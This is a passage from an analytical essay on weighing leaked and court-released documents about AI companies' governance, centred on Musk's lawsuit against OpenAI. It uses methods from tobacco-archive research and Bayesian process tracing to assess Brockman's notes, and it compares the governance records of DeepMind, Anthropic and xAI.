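A thorough search by an opponent can also produce evidence in a company's favour. Musk's lawyers had the money and legal power to look for a written agreement among the founders to deceive him, and they would have had every reason to show it to the jury. They showed jurors Brockman's notes instead. This is evidence that no such document exists, though the founders could still have reached an agreement aloud. Outsiders can't infer anything from the lack of a damaging document if nobody has searched the company's files.

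### Lessons from the tobacco archives

Researchers who study the tobacco industry have worked with incomplete sets of company documents since the first public release in 1994, but they have far more material than readers of the OpenAI documents do. The main tobacco collection now has more than 14 million documents, according to *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*, a study of the industry's influence in Zimbabwe. Tobacco researchers have more because two legal settlements in 1998 and a later federal racketeering ruling require the companies to publish the internal documents they produce in discovery in lawsuits over smoking and health, as *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* explains. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the public sees mainly the pages that somebody attached to a filing or showed to the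 jury.

There are so many tobacco industry documents that researchers could establish patterns without relying on a few striking lines. *Implications of the tobacco industry documents for public health and policy*, a review of the research, concludes that the industry deceived policymakers and the public for decades. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found a less expected pattern: scientists at Philip Morris consistently thought that other factors mattered at least as much as nicotine in driving people to smoke. A reader looking for one line admitting that nicotine is addictive could easily have missed this.

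Several of the researchers' warnings about gaps in the tobacco collections apply directly to AI companies. The most important is that the papers come from companies that were sued. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* could say little about the early interests of Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match, because none of them was a defendant in the lawsuits that produced the archive. The same problem can arise within one company. British American Tobacco (BAT) was a defendant but its Chinese subsidiary was not, so *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* had few of the subsidiary's own papers and used the files of people elsewhere in BAT who corresponded with it.

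Tobacco archives are also missing documents because of privilege claims. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that companies often label documents as legal communications to avoid publishing them. According to the study of the Institute of Medicine report, for example, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson withheld drafts of their presentations to the committee writing the report. Drafts are especially useful for studying motives because they show which reasons a company considered and then removed.

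Tobacco companies also destroyed documents. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which traces how the companies set up joint bodies to fight regulation, concludes that its findings probably understate what those bodies did. That inference is reasonable for companies known to have destroyed papers, because people seldom destroy evidence of their own good conduct. It would be unfair to assume the same about a company just because its record has gaps.

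A missing document is harder to interpret when researchers expected to find it, as in the study of smokeless tobacco in Europe. Europe banned snus, a moist tobacco that users put under the lip, in 1992, and the researchers found no papers showing that the industry had kept up a campaign against the ban. After extensive searches, they thought it unlikely that the collection was at fault. How much a missing document shows depends on how likely the search was to find it if it existed. The absence of a plan in Brockman's notes is informative because Musk's lawyers had good access to them. We can't draw the same inference from a lack of notes if a founder never kept any.

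Tobacco researchers use mostly simple methods. *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants of Breast Cancer* summarises the usual procedure. Researchers start with a list of search terms, add the names, projects and budgets they come across, and search again. When a search returns too many documents, they review the first 50 to 350, and they can sort the results by date to build a timeline. The searcher's choices are therefore another source of selection. The Zimbabwe researchers screened more than 5,000 documents and examined 45 in detail, but they say how they searched, so others can repeat the search and look for what they missed. Neither Musk's lawyers nor OpenAI's have explained how they chose their extracts.

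People who expect outsiders to read their documents avoid plain words, so researchers also search for euphemisms. *Smuggling as the "key to a combined market"*, a study of BAT in Lebanon, used the search terms "transit", "duty not paid" and "general trade", all euphemisms for smuggled cigarettes. A search for "smuggling" alone would have made the company look better than it was. Someone searching an AI company's files for "profit" might miss documents that use "upside", "comp" or "economics", the word Brockman used when he weighed Musk's terms.

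The best check is a record that the company did not write. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* investigates smuggling into China by comparing official figures for legal imports, the imports that tobacco companies reported, and BAT's own figures for sales there. The sales were much larger than the imports could explain. The documents suggested that the difference was smuggling, and the figures showed that this was more than one employee's careless remark. For OpenAI, a similar check would compare the founders' claims about needing money with the prices of processors and the donations that actually arrived.

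Even a very good archive is better evidence of what people tried to do than of what they achieved. The study of the Institute of Medicine report found that tobacco companies had coordinated carefully to influence the committee, but the researchers warn that the written record alone cannot prove that these efforts changed the report.

Which industries people study also depends on where the documents are. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* counted 361 articles published up to April 2011. Of these, 325 used documents from tobacco companies, 20 used documents from pharmaceutical companies, and only one used documents from an alcohol company. It would be a mistake to treat these counts as a measure of how badly each industry behaved, and people make much the same mistake when they compare AI companies by the number of embarrassing emails each has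 produced.

### The record for other AI companies

Google DeepMind went through a dispute over control that resembles OpenAI's, but almost none of the internal documents from it are public. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million. Its founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks and rejected their request. The founders had suggested, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI.

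This is the reason they gave, and it may have been sincere. More independence would also have given the founders more power, as it would have for OpenAI's founders in 2017. A reader can compare OpenAI's public explanation with private notes from the same month, whereas the evidence about DeepMind is mostly what participants told journalists. Sebastian Mallaby had exceptional access to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, interviewing him for more than thirty hours for a biography, but Hassabis knew he was speaking for publication.

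DeepMind's position has since weakened. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and that employees in London wondered whether Google was completing a shift of power to its headquarters in California. The public record does not establish whether it was. A reader who knows DeepMind only from court papers will see Hassabis mostly through the emails of OpenAI's founders, who were afraid of him.

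Anthropic has published more about its structure, but nearly all of it was written for outsiders. The most unusual feature of that structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees and holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board. Anthropic tries to ensure that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. On its web page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it explains that it wanted its directors to be able to balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose when a decision has consequences far beyond the company.

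In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives much the same reason for the Trust and discloses a second source of control. Just before the sale, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders will receive a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote in most stockholder votes, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

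Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shares if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, and that the share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. His figures imply that the seven co-founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic's stock, so the share gives them about five times as much voting power as their stake would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and points out that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust.

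The founders may want this power to protect a safety mission from shareholders, or simply to stay in charge. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which is evidence against greed but little evidence about a wish for control, because a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. At OpenAI, emails show Musk asking for initial control and two co-founders objecting that he might never give it up. If anyone at Anthropic raised a similar objection to the Class F share, the messages are not public.

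A securities filing is selective in a different way from a diary. Companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors, so Anthropic had good reason to be blunt about who controls the votes. It warned that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. It had much less reason to discuss its founders' motives. Mowshowitz complains that, to sound like a normal business, the company plays down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. He may be right, but lawyers write filings for people deciding whether to buy shares, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

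The choice of trustees is somewhat better evidence. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have. The four whom Lichtenberg names are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with no background in AI can still restrain a company, so this doesn't show that the stated purpose was false, but a safety researcher in the fifth seat would make it easier to believe.

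A few internal messages from Anthropic have leaked. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of one in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". OpenAI's founders had also decided that their mission needed money they had once hoped to do without. But Amodei needed to persuade a large staff and could expect his message to leak, so it is closer to an announcement than to Brockman's notes. In 2026 reporters obtained far longer private notes by Amodei, but these date from his years at OpenAI, and people have used them mainly to judge that company.

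The most awkward comparison for Musk is his own company, xAI. It began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, about three months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its commitments. The two cases are not equivalent, because xAI had taken no charitable donations based on its status. Still, dropping the status was a public act by Musk, and it deserves an explanation.

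Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude from the trial all evidence about xAI's business, its chatbot Grok and its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She refused to exclude most of it and called xAI's corporate structure "highly relevant". But she also ruled out a "mini-trial" on the details of xAI's articles of incorporation, the document in which a company would normally state a public purpose. That was a sensible way to keep a trial about OpenAI short, but it left xAI's reasons for dropping its public benefit status largely unexamined.

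### Did OpenAI behave worse, or did Musk sue it?

Of these companies, OpenAI has by far the most damaging documents on record, mainly because of Musk's lawsuit. Without it, Brockman's notes would still be private, Sutskever would not have answered questions about his memo under oath, and the 2022 plan to take the nonprofit out of formal control might be unknown. A similar lawsuit against Anthropic, Google or xAI would almost certainly uncover embarrassing documents too. The calculation with 300 notes suggests that even honest founders would have trouble getting through discovery without handing over something embarrassing.

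OpenAI's own conduct, however, helped cause the lawsuit that led to the release of its papers. It had taken Musk's donations as a charity and then moved its staff and technology into a company with investors, which gave him something to sue about. Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation with shareholders, so no donor could complain that it had abandoned a nonprofit. Musk also had a rival company and an enormous fortune, and a poorer donor with the same complaint would probably have stopped giving instead of suing.

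Some of the evidence against OpenAI doesn't depend on the lawsuit, such as the dismissal of Altman, the removal of the profit caps and the abandoned proposal to end the nonprofit's control. Outsiders can compare these acts with the public acts of other labs. OpenAI then looks less exceptional, and its changes stand out mainly because it had promised more. xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status, and Google refused DeepMind's request for independence. Anthropic has kept its Trust but given its founders a controlling vote on most other matters.

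The fairest way to compare private conduct would be to use files that cover several companies. Google owns DeepMind and, as Lichtenberg reports, holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, so its records probably include negotiations with the leaders of both. The people writing them would have had similar habits and reasons for caution, whichever lab they were discussing. Tobacco researchers used this method when they looked for information about BAT's Chinese subsidiary in other people's files. If Google's executives repeatedly noted that one lab gave up safeguards for money and the other refused, that would be better evidence of a difference than even many diary entries from one side.

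People who have worked at more than one lab can also compare them, but many of the best-placed witnesses have a stake in the answer. Amodei and Jack Clark, for example, have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they would profit if customers trusted OpenAI less. Someone who left both companies and kept no shares in either would be more useful.

More documents may become available through shareholder lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public, and shareholders often sue listed companies when they think executives have misled them. These lawsuits would mostly concern money and statements to investors, so the documents would be skewed toward those subjects. But if judges allowed discovery against both companies on similar claims, readers could compare how often each company's leaders privately contradicted their public statements.

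## Methods for weighing the documents, with a worked example

Future lawsuits may bring out more documents, but readers already disagree about the ones they have. Two people can study the same pages of Brockman's notes and reach opposite conclusions about whether OpenAI's founders created a for-profit company chiefly for their own gain or because they needed capital. Historians and political scientists often have to explain decisions from incomplete records, and their methods can at least help such readers identify where they disagree.

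This example uses four items from the record. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November he listed OpenAI's options, with a for-profit company first and a well-funded nonprofit second. The founders waited until March 2019 to create the for-profit company. They had agreed in 2017 that the work would need billions of dollars.

### Source criticism

Historians examine a document before they use it to explain anything, a practice called source criticism. In an 1898 manual, the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos divided it into two parts. In external criticism, historians find out where a document came from and whether the surviving copy is accurate. In internal criticism, they work out what the author meant and whether the author was sincere and in a position to know. In practice, they ask who wrote the document, when,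 for whom, and with what knowledge and interest.

The $1 billion line holds up well against these questions because Brockman wrote it for himself about his own wishes. But he did not know what position OpenAI would be in by 2019. The line is direct evidence of one founder's thoughts during a negotiation and only indirect evidence of why OpenAI created a company eighteen months later.

The list of options has the same author and the same intended reader, but the public copy is worse. OpenAI quotes the list inside its own commentary, not in the long extract from the notes that it printed. The numbers one to three are in square brackets, which editors normally use for text they have added. OpenAI calls it an "ordered list", but if OpenAI supplied the numbers, Brockman may have written down three possibilities without ranking them. Elsewhere in the entry he wrote that they would have preferred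 the b-corp, which supports ranking the company option first. He doesn't say how they ranked the other two options, a well-funded nonprofit and quitting to start something new.

Establishing the wait until March 2019 requires only dates, not a judgment of anyone's sincerity, but it is hard to decide when the wait ended. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the company in August 2018, and he had described a commercial venture to Microsoft that March. By OpenAI's account, the founders were already discussing an initial coin offering in January 2018, a public sale of new digital tokens that was meant to raise $10 billion and would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI has an interest in this account because it also says that Musk agreed to the plan. But the January 2026 order, as published by FindLaw, quotes Altman's work in January 2018 on a structure "that does not rely on a public offering",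 which suggests that a public offering had been under discussion.

Evidence for the agreement about money includes Sutskever's hardware estimate and Musk's reaction to the $10 billion figure. Gonzalez Rogers treats the founders' concern as undisputed, though she refers more cautiously to "large amounts of capital". None of these passages quotes Altman giving a figure.

### The four tests of process tracing

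Source criticism shows what a document is good evidence of, but not which explanation of a decision it supports. To work that out, political scientists use process tracing, which means looking within a single case for clues that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under another.

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests. Collier adapted them from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, who had built on Stephen Van Evera's work. The tests differ in whether passing is necessary for accepting an explanation, sufficient, both or neither. Collier illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is killed.

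A straw in the wind is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to confirm a hypothesis. Straker had a bill for an expensive dress in his pocket, and his wife knew nothing about the dress. This suggests that he may have needed money, but it doesn't show that he planned to throw a race.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to stay viable, but passing doesn't prove it. A man named Simpson could have killed Straker only if he had a weapon. He was carrying one, so he remained a suspect, but so would anyone else with a weapon.

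Smoking-gun evidence is enough to confirm a hypothesis, but the hypothesis can be true without it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", someone drugged the curried mutton that the maid brought to the stable boy, which shows that the plot began in Straker's household. If the boy's supper had been harmless, someone in the household could still have been guilty.

Passing a doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient for accepting an explanation, so it confirms that explanation and eliminates the rest. A single clue rarely does this in social science, but an investigator can sometimes get the same result by combining several, as Holmes did when he cleared the human suspects and concluded that the horse had kicked Straker.

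Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same clue can belong in different ones. For example, readers who assume that a timid man could never commit a savage murder will treat Simpson's timidity as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while those who think it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind and still consider him a suspect.

The $1 billion line is straw-in-the-wind evidence of a motive of personal gain. It isn't sufficient to establish that motive, because a founder who mainly needed capital could still wonder about his own fortune while negotiating over shares. It isn't necessary either, since many people who want to be rich never write it down. Anyone who calls the line a smoking gun must assume that only a founder driven by money would ask himself such a question.

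The list of options is straw-in-the-wind evidence that weakly favors the need for capital as the motive. A founder who mainly wanted wealth would normally rather quit and start a company, where he could own shares, than work for a nonprofit that could give him none. Brockman apparently ranked the nonprofit above quitting. But he ranked a company first, and if he had cared only about capital, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" should have suited him about as well. He may have doubted that donors would keep paying, or he may have wanted something from a company other than its ability to raise money.

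The wait is also weak evidence that the motive was capital. Founders who wanted shares had good reason to hurry after Musk left in February 2018, but founders who wanted computers could try donors first. The planning during 2018 makes this evidence weaker still.

The agreement that OpenAI needed billions is a hoop test for the capital explanation. If the founders had thought donations would be enough, they could not have created the company chiefly to raise money. Because they did not think so, the explanation passes the test. This only slightly weakens the rival explanation, that the founders wanted to get rich, because founders with that motive would also have known what processors cost.

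None of the four is a smoking gun. A smoking gun for personal gain would be a message in which a founder turned down enough donations to keep the nonprofit going because he wanted shares. One for the capital motive would be a record of the founders offering to take no shares in the new company and still wanting to create it. Nothing published from OpenAI's files comes close to either.

### From four tests to likelihood ratios

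Three straws and a passed hoop don't add up to an answer, because the tests give no way to combine clues that point in different directions. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, replace the tests with likelihood ratios, on the ground that evidence always supports an explanation to some degree and never simply passes or fails. For two explanations, personal gain and capital, and a piece of evidence E, their formula is:

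P(gain | E) / P(capital | E) = [P(gain) / P(capital)] × [P(E | gain) / P(E | capital)]

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior odds, on the left, are how much more probable gain is than capital once the reader knows E. The first bracket contains the prior odds, which are the same comparison before the reader knew E. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if gain was the chief motive divided by the probability of E if capital was. A ratio above 1 favours gain, a ratio below 1 favours capital, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 become 3/4, or 75%.

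The four tests then become four patterns of likelihood. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of the clue if the explanation is true | Chance if a rival is true | If the clue is there | If it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for | 10 to 1 against |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 against |
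| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 for | 99 to 1 against |

A label such as "smoking gun" can also make a clue sound stronger than it is. Fairfield and Charman point to a published example of a smoking gun that had a 20% chance of appearing under one explanation and a 5% chance otherwise. That ratio is only 4 to 1, while they suggest about 1,000 to 1 for decisive evidence. They measure strength in decibels, adding 10 for each tenfold increase in the ratio, so the example comes to 6 decibels and decisive evidence to 30.

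Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals, not just with the claim that it is false. If police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene, it is strong evidence against A when the only other suspect is a stranger, but it may be weak evidence when the only other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. In Fairfield's research on a 2005 Chilean tax reform, one set of interviews favoured her explanation by about 1,000 to 1 over one rival but only by about 2 to 1 over another. "The founders were not greedy" is therefore too vague to test against Brockman's notes, because founders who needed computers, founders who distrusted Musk and founders who feared Google would have written different things.

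They also advise readers to treat the evidence as "this source stated X", not as X itself, because a source's reasons for lying depend on which explanation is true. At the trial, Brockman said that his remark about making money reflected disappointing fundraising. He would say this if capital was the chief motive, because it was true, but he would also have a strong reason to say it if the chief motive was gain. Since he was nearly as likely to say it in either case, his statement should hardly change the odds.

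### The calculation

Start with even prior odds, 1 to 1, which means favouring neither explanation before looking at the four items. Suppose a founder who mainly wanted wealth was twice as likely to write the $1 billion line as one who mainly needed capital. That gives the line a ratio of 2. Give the list of options a ratio of 0.7 and the wait a ratio of 0.8, because both point gently towards capital. The agreement about billions gets a ratio of 1 on the assumption that founders with either motive would have agreed, so it drops out. Then:

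1 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12

The odds are 1.12 to 1 in favour of personal gain, a probability of about 53%. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that the smallest change in belief people can reliably judge is one decibel, roughly the difference between even odds and 5 to 4. Odds of 1.12 to 1 amount to half a decibel, so it would be a mistake to report them as a finding that personal gain was more likely than not.

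Suppose another reader thinks the $1 billion line was five times as likely to come from a founder who mainly wanted wealth as from one who mainly needed capital. The odds then rise to 2.8 to 1, and the probability of personal gain to about 74%. The two readers disagree only about how often a founder who mainly needed capital would privately ask himself what would make him a billionaire. With these numbers, personal gain is the more probable motive whenever a reader sets the ratio for that line above about 1.8.

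The line shows that Brockman cared about money, which few people would dispute. It is weaker evidence that money came before the need for capital, and Musk's lawyers had searched his notes for lines like it. A ratio near 2 therefore seems easier to defend than one near 5.

Other judgements also matter because the starting result is so close to even. Each row of the next table changes one ratio and keeps the others fixed.

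| Item | Type of test | Ratio, gain to capital | A different judgement | Gain then has a probability of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The $1 billion line | Straw in the wind | 2 | 5, if founders who mainly needed capital rarely write such things | 74% |
| The list of options | Straw in the wind | 0.7 | 1, if OpenAI added the ranking | 62% |
| The wait until March 2019 | Straw in the wind | 0.8 | 1, if the plans of early 2018 mean there was hardly a wait | 58% |
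| The agreement about billions | Hoop, for capital | 1 | 0.8, if founders who wanted wealth were less likely to agree | 47% |

The prior odds are also a judgement. A reader who knows how expensive AI research is might start at 2 to 1 for capital, and the original ratios would then give gain a probability of about 36%. Fairfield and Charman suggest that authors can avoid disputes over the starting point by publishing only their likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own prior odds.

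### Several lines by one author

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent of each other under each explanation. That assumption is doubtful here because Brockman wrote both the $1 billion line and the list of options. It becomes even more doubtful if a reader adds his remark, a few days after the list, that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

Taken alone, that remark might have a 40% chance of appearing if gain was the chief motive and a 20% chance if capital was. This would be another ratio of 2, raising the odds for gain from 1.12 to 2.24, or a probability of about 69%. But the reader already knows that Brockman wrote about his own fortune in September. Someone who does this once will probably do it again, whatever his chief motive, so both chances should be higher. If they become 60% and 50%, the ratio is only 1.2, and the probability of gain is about 57%.

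In the formula, this means that the reader must judge each new item given the explanation and everything already counted:

P(E1 and E2 | gain) = P(E1 | gain) × P(E2 | gain and E1)

Fairfield and Charman note that such dependence can raise the value of a new item as well as lower it. If Brockman mainly wanted wealth and was frank with himself about it in September, it is more surprising that he put a nonprofit ahead of starting his own company in November. Someone who accepts OpenAI's ranking of the list could therefore argue that the list should count more heavily for capital after the $1 billion line than it would alone.

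One passage can also change what another means. In Brockman's notes of November 6, Zilis asks how he is going to "raise the billions in the non-profit", and Brockman used nearly the same phrase within days. This makes it more likely that he was thinking at least partly of OpenAI's budget, which brings the ratio for his remark closer to 1.

When several pieces of evidence are this closely connected, treating them as one is often easier. Fairfield did this with interviews of a former Chilean president and a finance ministry official, who had probably discussed the reform with each other and shared a view of it. A reader of Brockman's notes could group all his remarks about money and judge once how likely the set would be under each explanation.

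### Mixed motives

The calculation so far omits the answer many people would find most natural, that the founders wanted both. Calling one motive "chief" does not solve the problem, because two motives can matter about equally.

Fairfield and Charman discuss a similar case, in which presidents who abandoned protectionist promises may have done so to serve voters or to enrich themselves. They suggest five hypotheses about the motive: almost entirely the first, mostly the first, both about equally, mostly the second, and almost entirely the second. The hypotheses have to be mutually exclusive, so the analyst has to define "mostly" before judging the evidence.

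Three hypotheses are enough to show the effect on the OpenAI example. Each starts with a probability of one third, and the likelihood of each item under "chiefly capital" is set at 1 for comparison. A founder with both motives would be almost as likely to write the $1 billion line as one who cared chiefly about gain, but would be more willing to accept a nonprofit or a delay.

| Explanation | $1 billion line | List of options | Wait | Product | Probability |
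| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiefly capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28% |
| Both about equally | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.46 | 41% |
| Chiefly personal gain | 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 31% |

The probability of personal gain falls from 53% to 31% only because the reader has allowed for a mixture of motives, with no new evidence. The odds between gain and capital are still 1.12 to 1. Quoting the 53% without saying which explanations were being compared would badly mislead people.

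The wish to be independent of Musk also needs its own hypothesis. Brockman called wanting him out "the true answer", and he preferred a company with an "appropriate control structure". A founder who mainly wanted to escape Musk might have written both without caring much about wealth or computers. This motive would explain why the founders negotiated for a company in the summer of 2017 and gave up on Musk's version of it that September. It explains March 2019 less well, because Musk had left the board a year earlier.

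### Are the numbers invented?

The ratios in this example are not based on data, because nobody has studied the private notes of many founders, sorted the founders by their real motives and counted how often each group wrote about becoming a billionaire. Fairfield and Charman concede that there is no clear procedure for turning this kind of evidence into precise probabilities, and that numbers may only hide vague judgements behind "false precision". They also warn that when the evidence is mixed, small changes to the ratios may reverse the conclusion, as they do here.

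The problem gets worse as evidence accumulates. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, imagine a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence, nine for her explanation and three against. One of the nine is a secret memo. If she gives the memo a ratio of 50 and each of the other pieces a ratio of 5, for or against, the odds are 156,250 to 1 in her favour. A colleague who agrees about which pieces count for and against, but gives the memo a ratio of 2 and the others 1.5, gets odds of about 15 to 1.

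*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) concludes that the method in its current state adds more bias than it corrects in many respects. A researcher who picks her own ratios can favour her own theory without noticing, although supporters had said that the method prevents researchers from favouring evidence for what they already believe.

López and colleagues try to avoid the problem by counting pieces of evidence. They imagine a pool of all the evidence a researcher could have found. The researcher's explanation implies that more than half of the pool supports it, while the rival explanation implies that half or less does. They then calculate how likely the observed count would be under each explanation, averaging over all the shares that explanation allows. If nine of twelve pieces support the researcher's explanation, the odds in its favour are about 21 to 1, or only 2.7 to 1 if the rival is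 assigned the share that best fits the count.

The averaging version of their formula reverses the result for OpenAI, because it counts the items equally and the $1 billion line no longer weighs more than the others. One of the three straws points to gain and two point to capital, which makes the odds 5 to 11, or about 31% for gain. This doesn't make counting the better method, since three items are far too few and a reader may have good reasons to think that one document matters more than another. Fairfield and Charman quote Leibniz's remark that people should weigh evidence, not count it.

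López and colleagues also test how much a biased search would matter. With nine of twelve pieces supporting the researcher's explanation, the odds fall below their threshold of 20 to 1 if she was 1% more likely to find a supporting piece than an opposing one. If she counts the memo as ten ordinary pieces, the odds stay above the threshold until she is 2.33 times as likely to find supporting evidence. Musk's lawyers looked for damaging lines and OpenAI looked for harmless ones. Both searches were surely biased by more than 1%, so a simple tally of quotations from either side is very weak evidence.

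Another objection is that the list of explanations is never complete. The formula can only divide belief among explanations already proposed, and the best one may be missing. Fairfield and Charman say that when a new one appears, researchers should start again and assign new prior odds. This is sound advice, but it makes every probability in the example provisional. The probability of personal gain might fall again if a reader added the wish for independence from Musk as an explanation, and further if they added the fear that Google would reach AGI first.

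The best reply is that people who refuse to use numbers still make the same judgements. Anyone who says that Brockman's notes prove greed, or who dismisses them, has decided how likely an honest founder was to write them. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) recalls the political scientist Macartan Humphreys remarking that the method makes "the judgments we had to be making anyway" more transparent.

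Fairfield and Charman think the method is most useful for finding exactly where two people disagree. If someone at 53% and someone at 74% write down their ratios instead of arguing about Brockman's character, they will find that they differ over a single line, and they can look for evidence about it. The private notes of founders who stayed at nonprofits would help, because if many of them also daydreamed about getting rich, a ratio of 5 would be hard to defend.

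This reply is a good reason to use numbers to locate a disagreement, but not to rely on the final percentage. Even Fairfield and Charman don't want to require the full calculation everywhere, because their analysis of one Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others. Readers can get much of the benefit by naming the rival explanations and asking how surprising a document would be under each.

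### A checklist for the next leaked email

1. Find out who wrote the email, to whom, on what date, and who released it.
2. Read the whole message and the messages on either side of it. Look for dots, brackets and words that an editor may have added.
3. Separate what the writer knew at first hand from what they had heard or guessed, and ask what they wanted from the reader.
4. Write down at least three explanations for the decision, including a mixture of motives, before deciding what the email shows.
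5. Ask how likely this person was to write this email under each explanation. If it was about equally likely under all of them, set it aside, however embarrassing it is.
6. Check whether you have already counted something similar by the same writer or from the same quarrel. If so, give the new email less weight.
7. Ask who searched the files, what they were hoping to find and how much they looked through.
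8. Change the judgement you are least sure of. If your answer changes with it, the email has not settled the question.
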